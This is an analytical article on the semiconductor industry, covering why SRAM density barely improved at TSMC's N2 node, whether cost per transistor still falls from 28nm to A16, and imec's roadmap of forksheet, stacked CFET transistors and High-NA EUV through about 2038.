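The memory cell in TSMC's N2 process measures 0.021 square micrometres, according to the summary of the company's 2025 paper for ISSCC, the industry's main conference on circuits. Before TSMC presented the details of N2, Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* reported that the cell had shrunk to about 0.0175 square micrometres, a 17 percent reduction that would have ended the stall.

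The smaller figure looks like an inference from the array density. If cells fill the same share of an array at N2 as at N3E, a rise from 31.8 to 38 Mb/mm² implies a cell of 0.021 × 31.8/38, or 0.0176 square micrometres. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's N2 process has a major advantage over Intel's 18A* inferred a density of 31.8 from Intel's 0.021 cell, apparently on the same assumption. Intel then announced a density of 38.1, the same as TSMC's, so TSMC's supposed advantage disappeared.

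*Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm* (LaPedus, 2025) explains that TSMC got the extra density by putting more cells on each bit line. When the memory reads one cell, the others on that line leak a little current, and if there are too many, the leakage hides the signal. TSMC's fin-based processes allowed at most 256 cells per line. Gate-all-around transistors have a higher ratio of on-current to leakage, so N2 allows 512, and twice as many cells can share the circuits at the end of the line.

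The longer line has more resistance and capacitance, which makes it hard to write to the cells at its far end. TSMC therefore moved some of the write-assist circuits there.

This method has a limit. The cells fill about 70 percent of the array at N5 and about 84 percent at N2. Removing everything else would raise density another 19 percent, to about 45 Mb/mm², but the memory can't work without amplifiers and write circuits.

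The density also did not require a 2nm process. Synopsys announced an equally dense memory made with the older fin-shaped transistors, though it ran at less than half the speed of memory made with the new ones, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Intel, Synopsys, TSMC All Unveil Record Memory Densities* (2025).

At 18A, Intel shrank its densest memory cell to 0.88 times the area of the one in its fin-based designs, and its faster cell to 0.77 times. Gate-all-around transistors can have any width, so Intel's designers could balance reading against writing without having to choose between one fin and two. But this brought Intel's densest cell down only to the size TSMC had reached in 2020. Backside power makes Intel's logic denser but doesn't help inside the memory cell, because Intel found that putting the vertical power connections there would make the cell significantly larger.

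*ISSCC 2026* (Ahmad, Wong and Nishball, 2026) reports figures from the phone-chip designer MediaTek, which compared N2 with N5 at that year's conference. Logic area fell by 40 percent, but the six-transistor memory cell that designers use where speed matters more than density shrank by 2 percent, and a larger eight-transistor version by 18 percent. The logic figure also supports the lower estimate of N2's density, since a rise from 137.6 to 236 MTr/mm² would reduce area by 42 percent, while TechInsights' estimate of 313 would reduce it by 56 percent.

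MediaTek was presenting an alternative cell, so it had a reason to stress how poorly the standard ones had shrunk. Its cell has ten transistors, but two cells fit together into a block with equal numbers of the two complementary types of transistor, which suits the layout rules for logic. MediaTek claims 22 to 63 percent more density than the standard eight-transistor cell. This suggests that logic has caught up enough in density for a cell with two more transistors to take up less space.

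Two similar test memories, both with a separate power supply for the cells, show an even smaller density gain than TSMC's headline figure. *A 3-nm FinFET 563-kbit 35.5-Mbit/mm2 Dual-Rail SRAM* describes a memory that holds 35.5 Mbit/mm² and uses 3.89 picojoules per access. Its 2nm counterpart holds 37.42 Mbit/mm² and uses 2.28 picojoules, according to *Technical Highlights from the 2026 Symposium on VLSI Technology and Circuits* (2026). The 2nm memory is therefore 5 percent denser and uses 41 percent less energy per access. The designs differ in more than their process, so the energy saving isn't all due to N2, but customers who buy N2 for its memory will probably notice the lower power use before the extra capacity.

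The claim that 2nm ended the stall is therefore about half right. Array density grew again, which is what a chip designer can use. But at 19 percent in the five years from N5 to N2, it would take about 20 years to double, against 6.4 years for logic on the leaked N2 figure, and the main source of the gain is nearly exhausted. (TSMC rounds its cell areas, so the cell may also have shrunk by a few percent without changing the published number.)

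TSMC's next full node, A14, may shrink memory cells more than recent nodes have. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* lists A14 at 1.23 times N2's logic density and 1.2 times its chip density, which TSMC calculates for a chip that is half logic. If only the logic shrank by that much, such a chip would be about 10 percent denser, not 20 percent. So if both ratios refer to the same chip, the memory and analog circuits together must shrink by about 15 percent. A published cell area for A14 would show how much of that comes from the memory cells.

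A larger reduction in cell size probably requires a different structure. IBM wants to stack the cell's two complementary types of transistor, so the gap between them would become a thin vertical layer. In a 2026 paper described by Futurum Group's *Look Past IBM’s 0.7nm Label*, IBM calculated that stacking would reduce the cell's height by more than 40 percent. IBM has made the key connection between the two levels on silicon, but it has not measured the reduction in a working memory.

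### A 50 MB cache at N5 and N2

The trade journalist Lammers reports that TSMC's Geoffrey Yeap gave the memory density of the N5 generation as 32 Mb/mm². At that density, a 50 MB (400 megabit) cache takes up 12.5 mm², compared with 10.5 mm² at N2's density of 38.1 Mb/mm². The memory cells cover about 8.8 mm² in both generations, while the other circuits in the cache shrink from 3.7 mm² to 1.7 mm².

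Under the old rule, the cache's area would have halved at 3nm and again at 2nm, to 3.1 square millimetres. The real cache at N2 is 3.4 times that size.

Suppose this cache sits on a 50-square-millimetre die and logic fills the remaining 37.5. At N2 the logic shrinks by 40 percent to 22.5 square millimetres, and the whole die shrinks to 33 square millimetres. The cache's share of the die rises from 25 to 32 percent. A designer who keeps the die at 50 square millimetres can fit 1.5 times as much of both logic and memory. If memory had shrunk as much as logic, the figure would be 1.67 times. With MediaTek's figure for fast cells, the gain would be slightly smaller than 1.5 times.

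If logic keeps shrinking and memory doesn't, memory will take up a growing share of the die, and each new node will save less area overall. Designers of AI chips with many arithmetic units can't leave the memory out, because those units need enough of it to keep them supplied with data.

### Moving the cache to another die

A memory cell that doesn't shrink also costs more to make when wafer prices rise. SemiAnalysis estimated that an N3E wafer costs about 35 percent more than an N5 wafer. If the cell, array and yield are the same on both, each bit also costs about 35 percent more. Designers therefore have a good reason to make the memory on an older process and use the newest one for logic.

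AMD was early to put cache on a separate die. In 2022 it began selling processors with an extra cache die bonded on top, a design it calls 3D V-Cache. AMD first used this design to add memory without enlarging the processor die. In the next generation, it moved the processor to the 5nm class but kept the cache die at the 7nm class, which sacrificed little density.

Intel has split its Clearwater Forest server processor in a similar way. According to Ahmad and colleagues, the cores and their nearest shared cache are on 18A dies, and the larger third-level cache is in base dies made on the older Intel 3 process. SemiAnalysis reports that AMD's MI400 AI processor will also mix nodes, with its compute dies on N2 and other parts on N3.

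Even with stacking, the smallest and fastest memories have to stay on the newest die, next to the arithmetic units, because moving data to another die takes time and energy. These memories often use the high-current cells that MediaTek found had shrunk by only 2 percent. Stacking also adds the cost of another die and a bonding step, so it is worthwhile only where the cache is large enough.

### Processors built around on-chip memory

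Some AI chips instead try to keep a whole model in SRAM. Nvidia spent $20 billion to get one such design from the start-up Groq, according to Jon Peddie Research's *Why SRAM chips are AI's favorite*. A language model has to read its parameters again for each new piece of text it produces, so faster memory gives faster answers. The article puts on-chip SRAM at 100 to 150 terabytes per second, against 1 to 2 for each stack of the DRAM that sits beside a graphics processor, so even eight stacks would supply at most 16.

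These designs suffer most from the stall because their main limitation is memory capacity. A model with 70 billion parameters stored in one byte each needs 70 gigabytes. A die at the reticle limit of 858 square millimetres would hold about 3.6 gigabytes if N5 memory covered it completely, so the model would need 20 dies. At N2 it would need 17. If memory had halved in area at each of the two steps from N5 to N2, five would be enough. Real chips also contain arithmetic units and connections, so they need considerably more dies.

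Cerebras has even less room to adapt because it makes each processor from an entire wafer. It can't make the chip any larger, so within one layer of silicon it can add memory only by increasing density or taking space from logic. Its CS-2 system has 40 gigabytes of SRAM. gentic.news' *Cerebras CS4 Stays on 5nm as SRAM Scaling Flattens*, relaying a post by SemiAnalysis, reports that the company will keep its next system on 5nm. According to the site, moving to 3nm would add only 5 to 10 percent more memory, which would turn 40 gigabytes into 42 to 44.

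That report is second-hand, but the decision would make sense. Cerebras would trade the denser, more efficient logic of 3nm for cheaper wafers and a mature yield. The stall also gives companies that build such chips some protection, since a competitor using a newer node can't fit much more memory on a wafer.

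## Whether transistors still get cheaper

For decades the cost of a transistor fell by 20 to 30 percent a year, but the decline slowed sharply after about 2012. Between 5nm and 2nm, the price chip designers pay per transistor has probably risen. TSMC doesn't publish what it charges, so the recent figures come from rumoured wafer prices and private models.

### The break-even rule

The cost of one working transistor is

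W / (S · d · Y)

where W is the cost of a processed wafer, S its area, d the transistor density and Y the yield. If fatal flaws land at random, with an average of D per unit of area, the yield for a die of area A is about

Y = e^(−A·D)

With 0.1 flaws per square centimetre, 90 percent of 100-square-millimetre phone chips work, but only 45 percent of 800-square-millimetre AI chips do. Transistors on the AI chip therefore cost twice as much, even on the same wafer at the same density. *Muchisim* (2023), a simulator for chip designers, uses a different formula, Murphy's model, which gives a slightly higher 47 percent for the AI chip. *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm, 2021) explains that makers also switch off the broken part of some faulty chips and sell them as lesser models.

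If a new node multiplies wafer cost by w, density by g and yield by y, it multiplies the cost per transistor by w / (g · y). At equal yield, that cost falls only if density rises faster than wafer cost. In Hutcheson's inflation example, costs rising 4 percent a year narrowly outpaced density. He calls even that rate optimistic, because general inflation doesn't account for the growing complexity of the process.

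Assuming equal yield favours the new node, because a young process usually has more defects. If the new node has 0.15 defects per square centimetre instead of 0.1, transistors cost 5 percent more on the phone chip and 49 percent more on the AI die.

Whether transistors get cheaper from N3 to N2 depends on which rumoured N3 wafer price is right. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers* lists N3 wafers at $18,000 to $20,000 and N2 wafers at $30,000. With TSMC's 15 percent density gain, each N2 transistor would cost 30 to 45 percent more than an N3 transistor. But TechNode's *TSMC sets 2nm wafer price at $30,000* (2025) puts the average N3 wafer at $25,000 to $27,000, which would make an N2 transistor between 3 percent cheaper and 4 percent more expensive. In July 2026, Digital Trends' *TSMC might set up a price hike* still put a 3nm wafer at about $19,500. Prices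 vary by customer and volume, and Apple probably pays less than most, so both rumours could be right for different customers.

### The long decline

Transistor density rose much faster than wafer costs for most of the industry's history. The cost of processing a square centimetre of silicon rose 5.5 percent a year from 1983 to 1998, according to Flamm, but yields also improved, so the cost of usable silicon rose more slowly. Chipmakers also occasionally moved to larger wafers, and each move sharply cut the cost per unit of area. The last move, to 300 millimetres, came around 2002. Intel expected 450-millimetre wafers to bring another cut at its 22nm node, but the industry never adopted them.

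In 2015 Intel published its own version of the cost formula, with every quantity set to 1 at its 130nm node of 2002. By the 14nm node of 2014, a square millimetre of processed wafer cost 2.5 times as much, but a transistor took up 4 percent of its 2002 area and cost 11 percent as much to make. The cost per transistor had therefore fallen by about 17 percent a year. Flamm was puzzled that the area per transistor shrank by exactly the same 38 percent at each node down to 22nm. He suspected that Intel had drawn a trend line instead of averaging its real products.

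Since most manufacturers keep their costs secret, Flamm also used prices to look for the slowdown. The Bank of Korea's export price index for DRAM fell 38 percent a year from 2005 to 2011 and then rose about 2 percent a year until 2016. The US government's index for microprocessors fell about 50 percent a year in the late 1990s, but only 3 percent a year from 2011 to 2015. An index of foundry wafer prices, adjusted for quality, fell 16 percent in 2005 and 8 percent in 2010, the last year of data.

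These indexes show that chip prices began falling more slowly, but manufacturing may not be the only cause. Weak competition may also have contributed, since three companies sold 80 to 90 percent of the world's DRAM by 2011 and Intel had few rivals in desktop processors. The microprocessor index also reflects changes in speed. Still, Flamm's judgement that manufacturing costs were falling much more slowly seems right, because so many different products show the same slowdown.

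### Did the decline stop at 28nm?

Zvi Or-Bach, who runs the chip-stacking company MonolithIC 3D, argued in 2014 that the cost per transistor had stopped falling at 28nm. Milind Shah, Google's head of chip packaging according to TechSpot's *Google IT hardware manager says Moore's Law has been dead*, agreed in a 2023 course at IEDM, the industry's main conference on transistors. As Or-Bach quotes him, the old reduction to 0.7 times the cost "stalled at 28 nm and remains flat gen over gen". Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* reported that Shah's chart showed the cost of 100 million transistors as flat or even rising since 28nm. Neither account gives the wafer prices or yields behind the chart, and Or-Bach has a commercial interest in the claim because his company sells an alternative to shrinking transistors.

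Flamm lists Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom among the chip designers that said at the time that their manufacturing costs were no longer falling as they used to. Nvidia and AMD skipped the 20nm node and made graphics chips at 28nm for five years. In 2015 the director of foundry marketing at Samsung, which was selling 14nm wafers, admitted that transistors cost more at 14nm and would keep getting more expensive.

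Intel's figures show its cost per transistor falling by more than half between its 32nm and 14nm nodes, which contradicts a complete stall. Estimates disagree partly because they include different costs. Intel's index probably covers only manufacturing, while a company that designs chips and has a foundry make them also pays for the design and a set of masks. A Gartner estimate quoted by Flamm put the cost of designing an advanced chip at $170 million for 28nm and $270 million for the 14nm class. The larger sum adds $27 per chip if the company makes ten million chips and $270 if it makes one million, so low-volume products can stop getting cheaper several nodes before phones do.

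Figures in *ChipletPart* (2025), a paper on dividing designs into several dies, also suggest that transistors got somewhat cheaper after 28nm. Between 45nm and 10nm, logic shrank about tenfold while a wafer became 2.6 times as expensive, so a logic transistor's cost fell to 26 percent of its 45nm level. Under the old scaling rule, a transistor at 28nm would have taken up 39 percent of its area at 45nm. Unless wafers got cheaper, its cost could not have fallen below 39 percent by then, so the rest of the fall must have come later. This is only a rough check because the two ratios come from different studies. Shah and Or-Bach were probably right that the old pace ended around 28nm, but costs may have kept falling slowly for high-volume logic.

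### Wafer prices from 7nm to A16

In *AI Chips* (2020), Khan and Mann estimated chip costs by node for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They estimated that a wafer cost $9,346 at 7nm and $16,988 at 5nm, according to CSET's *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs $17,000*. By their estimate, a large chip cost slightly more at 5nm ($238) than at 7nm ($233).

Those numbers imply about 40 working chips on a 7nm wafer and 71 on a 5nm one. The ratio of 1.78 is close to the density gain TSMC claimed for N5, but the measured gain in logic density was 1.52. At the measured gain, each 5nm transistor would cost about 20 percent more than a 7nm one.

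The wafer prices were probably wrong too. In *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices*, Jones (2020) objected that Khan and Mann had applied TSMC's average split between depreciation, other costs and profit to every node. TSMC writes off its equipment over five years, after which the cost of making a wafer drops by more than half. It keeps some of this saving, so its margins are lower on new processes and higher on old ones. Jones concluded that Khan and Mann's price was too high at 5nm and too low at 90nm. He sells a rival cost model and didn't publish his own prices, but his accounting argument is sound. It means the errors in price and density partly cancel out.

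The rumoured prices lead to a similar result. The calculation below divides them by the area of a 300-millimetre wafer and the density of the densest logic. It ignores faulty dies and the wasted edge of the wafer.

| Process | Rumoured wafer price | Densest logic (MTr/mm²) | Price per billion transistors |
|---|---|---|---|
| N7 | $10,000 | 90.6 | $1.56 |
| N5 | $16,000 | 137.6 | $1.65 |
| N3, lower rumour | $18,000–20,000 | 215 | $1.18–1.32 |
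| N3, higher rumour | $25,000–27,000 | 215 | $1.65–1.78 |
| N2 | $30,000 | 236 | $1.80 |

N2 transistors cost about 15 percent more than N7 transistors did seven years earlier. Adjusted for inflation at Hutcheson's rate of 4 percent a year, they are about 12 percent cheaper. If the old decline of 20 to 30 percent a year had continued, they would cost between 8 and 21 percent of the N7 price.

A chip that also contains memory and analog circuits does worse, because those parts shrink less. According to TSMC's figures, such a chip became about 1.4 times as dense between N5 and N2, while the rumoured wafer price rose to nearly 1.9 times its N5 level. Each transistor would then cost about a third more.

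*Foundry Economics in the AI Age* (Bajarin, 2026) estimates a larger rise for AI chips. In Bajarin's model, a billion transistors on a large AI die cost about $5.40 at N5 and about $11 at A16, TSMC's planned node with backside power. He thinks the cost stayed nearly flat through N3E and then rose. The model belongs to Creative Strategies, a consultancy that sells the full method and node-by-node results to subscribers. Bajarin says he had to piece the data together and that the direction is more reliable than the amounts.

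His N5 figure is plausible. A wafer has room for about 63 whole dies of the H100's size. At $16,000 a wafer, each die costs $254, or $3.17 per billion transistors, before losses. A yield of 59 percent raises the cost per billion transistors to about $5.40.

The doubling to $11 depends heavily on the price of an A16 wafer. Tom's Hardware lists it at $45,000, but inferred that this price was for A16 from a newspaper report that mentioned only "more advanced nodes". The price is 2.8 times that of an N5 wafer. Dividing 2.8 by the 1.4-fold density gain from N5 to N2 gives a doubling in cost per transistor, as in Bajarin's model. If backside power adds another 10 percent to density, the A16 figure falls to about $9.80, still within the range he considers plausible.

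Transistors on Nvidia's chips still seem to be getting cheaper. Rubin has 2.1 times as many transistors per die as the H100 on roughly the same area. If the price of a wafer rose from $16,000 to $19,000 and yield stayed the same, each transistor costs 43 percent less than on the H100. Even at $26,000 a wafer, it costs 23 percent less. But much of this saving came from a denser mix of circuits, a change Nvidia has little room to repeat.

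### TSMC's costs and TSMC's margin

A customer's price per transistor can rise because chips cost more to make or because the foundry makes more profit on them. Bajarin calls his figure a manufacturing cost, but he lists wafer prices among its inputs, so it apparently includes TSMC's profit.

That profit has grown. TSMC kept 59.5 percent of its revenue after manufacturing costs in the third quarter of 2025 (*Q3 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2025) and 67.7 percent in the second quarter of 2026 (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). TSMC credited the improvement in each quarter mainly to lower costs and fuller factories. A fuller factory spreads the cost of its tools over more wafers, so the margin can rise without a price increase.

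N2's gross margin was below TSMC's average at first. TSMC expected N2's rapid growth to lower the company's gross margin by 3 to 4 percentage points in the second half of 2026. If N2 brings in a tenth of revenue then, its margin would have to be about 35 points below that of TSMC's other business. The early price of an N2 wafer thus reflects high costs more than high profit. That should change as the process matures. TSMC expects N2 to be structurally more profitable than N3, which took until 2026 to reach the company's average margin, according to the summary in StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025).

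The higher cost of building and equipping factories accounts for roughly 30 percent of the rumoured $14,000 rise in wafer price from N5 to N2. Bajarin estimates that a factory making 50,000 wafers a month cost about $16 billion to build and equip at N5 and costs $28 to $30 billion at N2 and A16. Such a factory makes three million wafers in five years, so the capital cost per wafer rises from about $5,300 to between $9,300 and $10,000, an increase of $4,000 to $4,700.

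Wages, materials, electricity, maintenance and research explain some of the rest. In TSMC's accounts for 2004 to 2018, each dollar of depreciation came with about $1.45 of other costs. If that ratio still held, costs would account for 70 to 80 percent of the price rise and profit for the remainder. Jones's objection to using company averages for single nodes applies here too, so the split is rough. But higher profits can't be the whole explanation, because capital cost alone has risen by 75 to 88 percent, against a 40 percent gain in density for a mixed chip.

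They could explain much more of a $45,000 price for A16. Bajarin gives N2 and A16 the same range of capital costs, so capital costs don't justify charging 50 percent more for an A16 wafer. Either the rumoured price is too high, or A16 has large extra operating costs, or TSMC would earn far more on each wafer.

Capital costs rose partly because factories can reuse less of their old equipment. Bajarin estimates reuse at 60 to 70 percent in the last major transition and says it is falling sharply at the newest nodes, because gate-all-around transistors and backside power make many existing tools obsolete. Old tools can still be put to other uses, as TSMC is doing by converting some of its 5nm equipment to make 3nm wafers.

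The new processes also have more steps. The Tom's Hardware article *TSMC's 2nm process will reportedly get another price hike* predicted that N2 would need more EUV exposures, and perhaps two for some layers, on machines that cost around $200 million each. For backside power, the factory builds the transistors, bonds the wafer face down to a blank one, grinds the silicon down to a few micrometres and adds another set of metal wiring.

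TSMC also plans to raise prices on its existing nodes by 5 to 10 percent from 2027, according to MacRumors' *Apple Chipmaker TSMC Plans Price Hikes of Up to 10% in 2027* (2026), which relays a Nikkei Asia report. The report attributes the increases to the costs of materials, equipment and new overseas plants. Because a node's density stays the same, the increase makes every transistor on it more expensive. Customers who want more high-performance chips than they had forecast would pay another 10 to 15 percent. This surcharge seems to reflect scarce capacity more than production costs.

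TSMC promises that A14, due in 2028, will be close to 20 percent denser than N2. If N2 wafers still cost $30,000 then and yields are equal, the break-even rule implies that A14 transistors will be cheaper than N2's only if an A14 wafer costs less than about $36,000.

### When a dearer transistor pays for itself

Defenders of new nodes, including Zhang, reply that lower power use can make up for more expensive transistors. According to Bajarin, buyers of AI hardware now look at a system's performance per watt and per dollar, and at the revenue it can earn. Khan and Mann likewise considered leading-edge chips more cost-effective than older ones, although their model showed no manufacturing savings at 5nm.

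At Bajarin's costs, a chip with the H100's 80 billion transistors would cost about $430 to make at N5 and $880 at A16. If it ran at the same speed and used 30 percent less power at each of the two full steps, in line with the savings TSMC claims, its power would drop from 700 watts to 343. Over five years of continuous use, that would save about 15,600 kilowatt-hours, or $1,250 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, nearly three times the extra $450 for the silicon. This somewhat overstates the saving, because part of the 700 watts goes to memory chips that don't benefit from the new process.

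Silicon is also a small part of what buyers pay. Bajarin puts gross margins on AI processors at about 75%, so a chip that sells for $100 costs about $25 to produce, including its memory and package. If the processor silicon were half of that, doubling its cost would add $12.50, which a modest gain in speed could offset.

This argument works best for chips that run all day in a data centre. A controller in a washing machine is idle most of the time, so its maker has little reason to pay for lower power. Phones fall in between, since buyers value battery life, but a phone can't earn back its cost the way an AI processor can. High-performance computing, which includes AI, made up 66 percent of TSMC's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and smartphones 22 percent.

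The defenders are right that a node can be a good purchase even when its transistors cost more, but this doesn't restore the cycle of cheaper transistors and new uses that Hutcheson described. Bajarin thinks that without AI, rising costs would have drastically slowed progress at the leading edge. Shrinking transistors further now depends more on customers buying chips for AI, who will pay the premium only while computing earns them enough.

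## How much further transistors can shrink

Under the roadmap that imec updated in May 2026, logic would be about three times as dense by about 2038 as it is at 2nm. The plan relies heavily on stacking transistors, and it continues past TSMC's A14 to nodes called A10, A7, A5, A3 and A2, numbered in angstroms.

### imec's roadmap

imec's *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies* lists the nodes but gives no years, and press accounts disagree about them. Shilov (2026), in *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*, has A7 arriving in 2033 and A3 in 2038. Wccftech's *Sub 1nm process node technology won't arrive till 2034* has 2034 and 2040. For A2, Wccftech gives 2043, while *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026) gives about 2041.

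The table uses the earlier years, most of which also appear in TrendForce's *imec Roadmap Extends to A3 by 2038* (2026). The last column applies Bohr's formula to imec's dimensions, assuming that cells stay the same number of gate pitches wide as at N5.

| Node | Year | Gate pitch (nm) | Cell height (nm) | Density (MTr/mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2026 | 48 | 132 | 233 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 | 115 | 285 |
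| A10 | about 2030 | 42 | 90 | 390 |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 | – | – |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 | 64 | 548 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 | 50 | 756 |

The roadmap's near-term figures look realistic. The result for N2 is close to the leaked 236, and the 22 percent gain at A14 is about what TSMC promises. From N2 to A3, density rises 3.2-fold in twelve years, or one doubling about every seven years, compared with a 64-fold rise if it doubled every two years.

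The height of a cell is the number of wiring tracks that cross it times the distance from one wire to the next. N2 has six tracks 22 nanometres apart. A10 has 5.5 tracks, so its wires must be about 16.4 nanometres apart. A3 has three tracks in 50 nanometres, so its wires are about 16.7 nanometres apart. The wires therefore stop getting closer together after A10. eeNews Europe's *IMEC semiconductor roadmap shows end of metal-pitch scaling* described an earlier version of the roadmap in which this happened in 2030, at 12 to 16 nanometres.

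| Source of the gain | N2 to A10 | A10 to A3 |
|---|---|---|
| Closer wires | × 1.34 | × 0.98 |
| Closer gates | × 1.14 | × 1.08 |
| Fewer tracks per cell | × 1.09 | × 1.83 |
| Total | × 1.68 | × 1.94 |

Until about 2030, most of the gain comes from finer pitches. After that, nearly all of it comes from removing tracks, and reaching the roadmap's three tracks requires stacked transistors.

Gates stop getting closer together because each gate pitch has to hold a gate, an insulating spacer on either side and a metal contact. A shorter gate leaks more, a thinner spacer adds capacitance, and a narrower contact has more resistance.

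### Gate-all-around transistors and backside power

A fin-shaped transistor has its gate on three sides of the channel. A gate-all-around transistor replaces the fin with a stack of thin horizontal sheets and wraps the gate around each one. The gate can then shut off the current even when the channel is short. A stack of sheets can also carry as much current as several fins side by side, so the cell can be shorter. The direct gain in density has been small so far, as N2 showed, but imec expects the design to last at least three generations.

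To reach A10, imec wants to add an insulating wall between neighbouring transistors so that they can sit closer together, a design it calls the forksheet. imec's *The near-term logic technology roadmap* reports that the forksheet cuts cell height from 115 to 90 nanometres, which makes logic 1.28 times as dense. In imec's layouts, the memory cell also shrinks by 22 percent compared with A14, which would be a much larger reduction than at N3 and N2.

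The first version of the forksheet put the wall in the middle of the cell, where it had to be 8 to 10 nanometres thick and survive most of the later etching steps. imec built working devices this way but had doubts about mass production, so it moved the wall to the edge of the cell, where two cells share it and it can be about 15 nanometres thick. The evidence for this newer version came from simulations, in which A10 circuits needed the edge wall just to match the speed of A14 and 2nm circuits, so the smaller cells don't come with faster transistors.

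Backside power also saves space, by moving the power wires to the back of the chip. On the front, power may have to pass through 15 or more layers of wiring to reach the transistors. Intel's version connects to the transistor's contacts, while TSMC's connects directly to the source and drain, a design that is harder to make but saves more space. Intel claims roughly 10 percent more density, which is a reasonable estimate of the gain, and a chipmaker gets it only once. TSMC's first process with backside power, A16, has been delayed to 2027, according to Tom's Hardware. In imec's roadmap, some signal wires also move to the back, starting with A14.

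### High-NA EUV

The finest half-pitch a lithography machine can print in one exposure is about

k · λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect. The factor k depends on the process. Today's EUV machines have a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and an NA of 0.33, and they print a half-pitch of 13 nanometres, so k is about 0.32. High-NA machines raise the NA to 0.55, which brings the half-pitch down to 8 nanometres and the distance from wire to wire from 26 to 16.

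On imec's figures, N2's tightest wires are already too close together for a current machine to print in one exposure, so the factory has to print such a layer in two or more. A High-NA machine could print it in one, though that wouldn't by itself make the chip denser. Each High-NA machine costs about $400 million, roughly twice as much as a current one, according to Techzine's *TSMC* (2026). If it replaced two exposures with one at the same speed, machine time would cost about the same, and the factory would save the extra etching and alignment. But with today's masks, it prints only half the area per exposure, which complicates printing large dies.

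In April 2026 TSMC announced A13, a shrink of A14 due in 2029. TSMC (2026) claims an area saving of only 6 percent for A13. The company also said it would use no High-NA machines in production through 2029. Patria.cz's *Nové stroje od ASML jsou moc drahé*, which relays a Bloomberg report, says TSMC's Kevin Zhang called the machines very expensive.

In September TSMC said it will use High-NA machines in high-volume manufacturing from 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to start using High-NA EUV lithography in 2030*. Huang (2026) gives the same year in *TSMC, ASML's 2031 photomask target* and adds that TSMC wants larger masks ready for production by 2033. These masks would restore the full exposure area. TSMC hasn't named the first node that will use the machines, but Tom's Hardware expects it to be A10 or A11.

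Intel began using High-NA this year for some layers of 18A chips, and Samsung plans to use it for DRAM by about 2028, according to Soha's *TSMC, Samsung, Intel 'đặt cược' tương lai vào một cỗ máy*. Industry executives blame Intel's late adoption of ordinary EUV for low yields and delayed products. TSMC, the largest foundry, expects to reach A14 without High-NA, which imec's roadmap introduces at that node, but its delay doesn't show that High-NA has failed.

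### Stacking the two types of transistor

Logic cells contain n-type transistors, which turn on when the gate voltage is high, and p-type transistors, which turn on when it is low. A complementary field-effect transistor, or CFET, stacks one type on top of the other instead of placing them side by side, so the cell needs no extra room on the chip's surface for the second transistor or the gap between them.

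Stacking doesn't quite halve the area, because the lower transistor still needs connections and some of them have to pass the upper one. *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* notes that in Intel's experiments, stacking reduced the area of logic circuits by 30 to 50 percent, which would make them 1.4 to 2 times as dense. Wccftech reports a density gain of up to 80 percent, which is about what the cut from 5.5 tracks to three would yield.

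There are two ways to build a CFET:

- In the monolithic version, the factory grows all the layers for both transistors and patterns them together. The two line up automatically, but the structure is tall and narrow, and the factory has to etch and fill spaces deep inside it.
- In the sequential version, it patterns the upper and lower transistors separately. The steps are simpler, but the factory does some of them twice and flips the wafer twice. This distorts the wafer and makes alignment harder.

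imec thinks the monolithic version can reach production sooner. At a conference in 2026 it presented a better way to contact the lower transistors from the back of the wafer. They carried five times as much current as before, and the share of them that worked rose from 45 to 85 percent. This is good progress for a laboratory, but at 85 percent, only 4 percent of circuits with twenty such transistors would work.

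Other results are closer to a product. According to TrendForce, TSMC has demonstrated a test circuit of around 1,000 transistors. Samsung showed stacked transistors at a gate pitch of 42 nanometres, according to *2026 IEEE Symposium on VLSI Technology Images and Captions* (2026). This is the same pitch that imec plans for A10 to A5.

Smaller CFETs also have narrower channels, which carry less current. imec's *Advancing the development of monolithic CFETs* simulates a ring of 15 inverters at each node to find what would keep the circuit as fast as one at N2. A7 required reducing the capacitance around the gate. A5 also required the forksheet wall, and A3 required cutting the upper and lower channels along different directions of the silicon crystal. These changes only preserve speed, and power per unit of area still rises somewhat.

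imec itself has become less definite about when stacking will start. Its earlier articles had CFET taking over at A7. In September 2026 it called A7 the most likely starting point and listed two alternatives: pushing ordinary gate-all-around transistors to their limit, or splitting the chip into stacked layers made on different processes.

### Roadmaps that slip

In February 2023 imec expected High-NA to enter volume production in 2025 or 2026 and the A2 node to arrive by 2036. A version of imec's roadmap described in PC Gamer's *New chip industry roadmap* put A2 at 2039, and the 2026 version puts it at about 2041. The expected wait for A2 has therefore grown from 13 years in 2023 to about 15 years now.

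The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems has also pushed back its forecast for a half-pitch of 8 nanometres from 2028 to 2033, with 7 nanometres to follow a year later. Its editors partly attribute the delay to improved cell design and advanced packaging, which have reduced the need for finer pitches, and to backside power, which makes cells smaller without shrinking any critical dimension.

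This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Logic density has slowed to a doubling every four or five years at best, so the other methods have not fully replaced finer pitches. imec's dates are therefore best treated as the early end of a range. If A3 arrives five years late, in 2043, the doubling time from N2 becomes ten years.

### Earlier forecasts of the end

Forecasts that transistors would soon stop shrinking have often been wrong. According to the industry's previous international roadmap, quoted in *Looking to the Future*, such forecasts had appeared every 5 to 10 years since the 1980s, but whenever one method of scaling ended, another took over.

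The most persistent argument against further shrinking was that a pattern much finer than the wavelength of light should blur. Better lenses, masks and light-sensitive films kept pushing that limit back. In 2017 An Steegen, then at imec, said in its *Vision technologies to extend semiconductor scaling* that the industry would ideally have EUV for the 10nm node. EUV wasn't ready, so chipmakers printed fine layers in several exposures with older light sources. TSMC began making N7 that way in 2018, a year before it adopted EUV.

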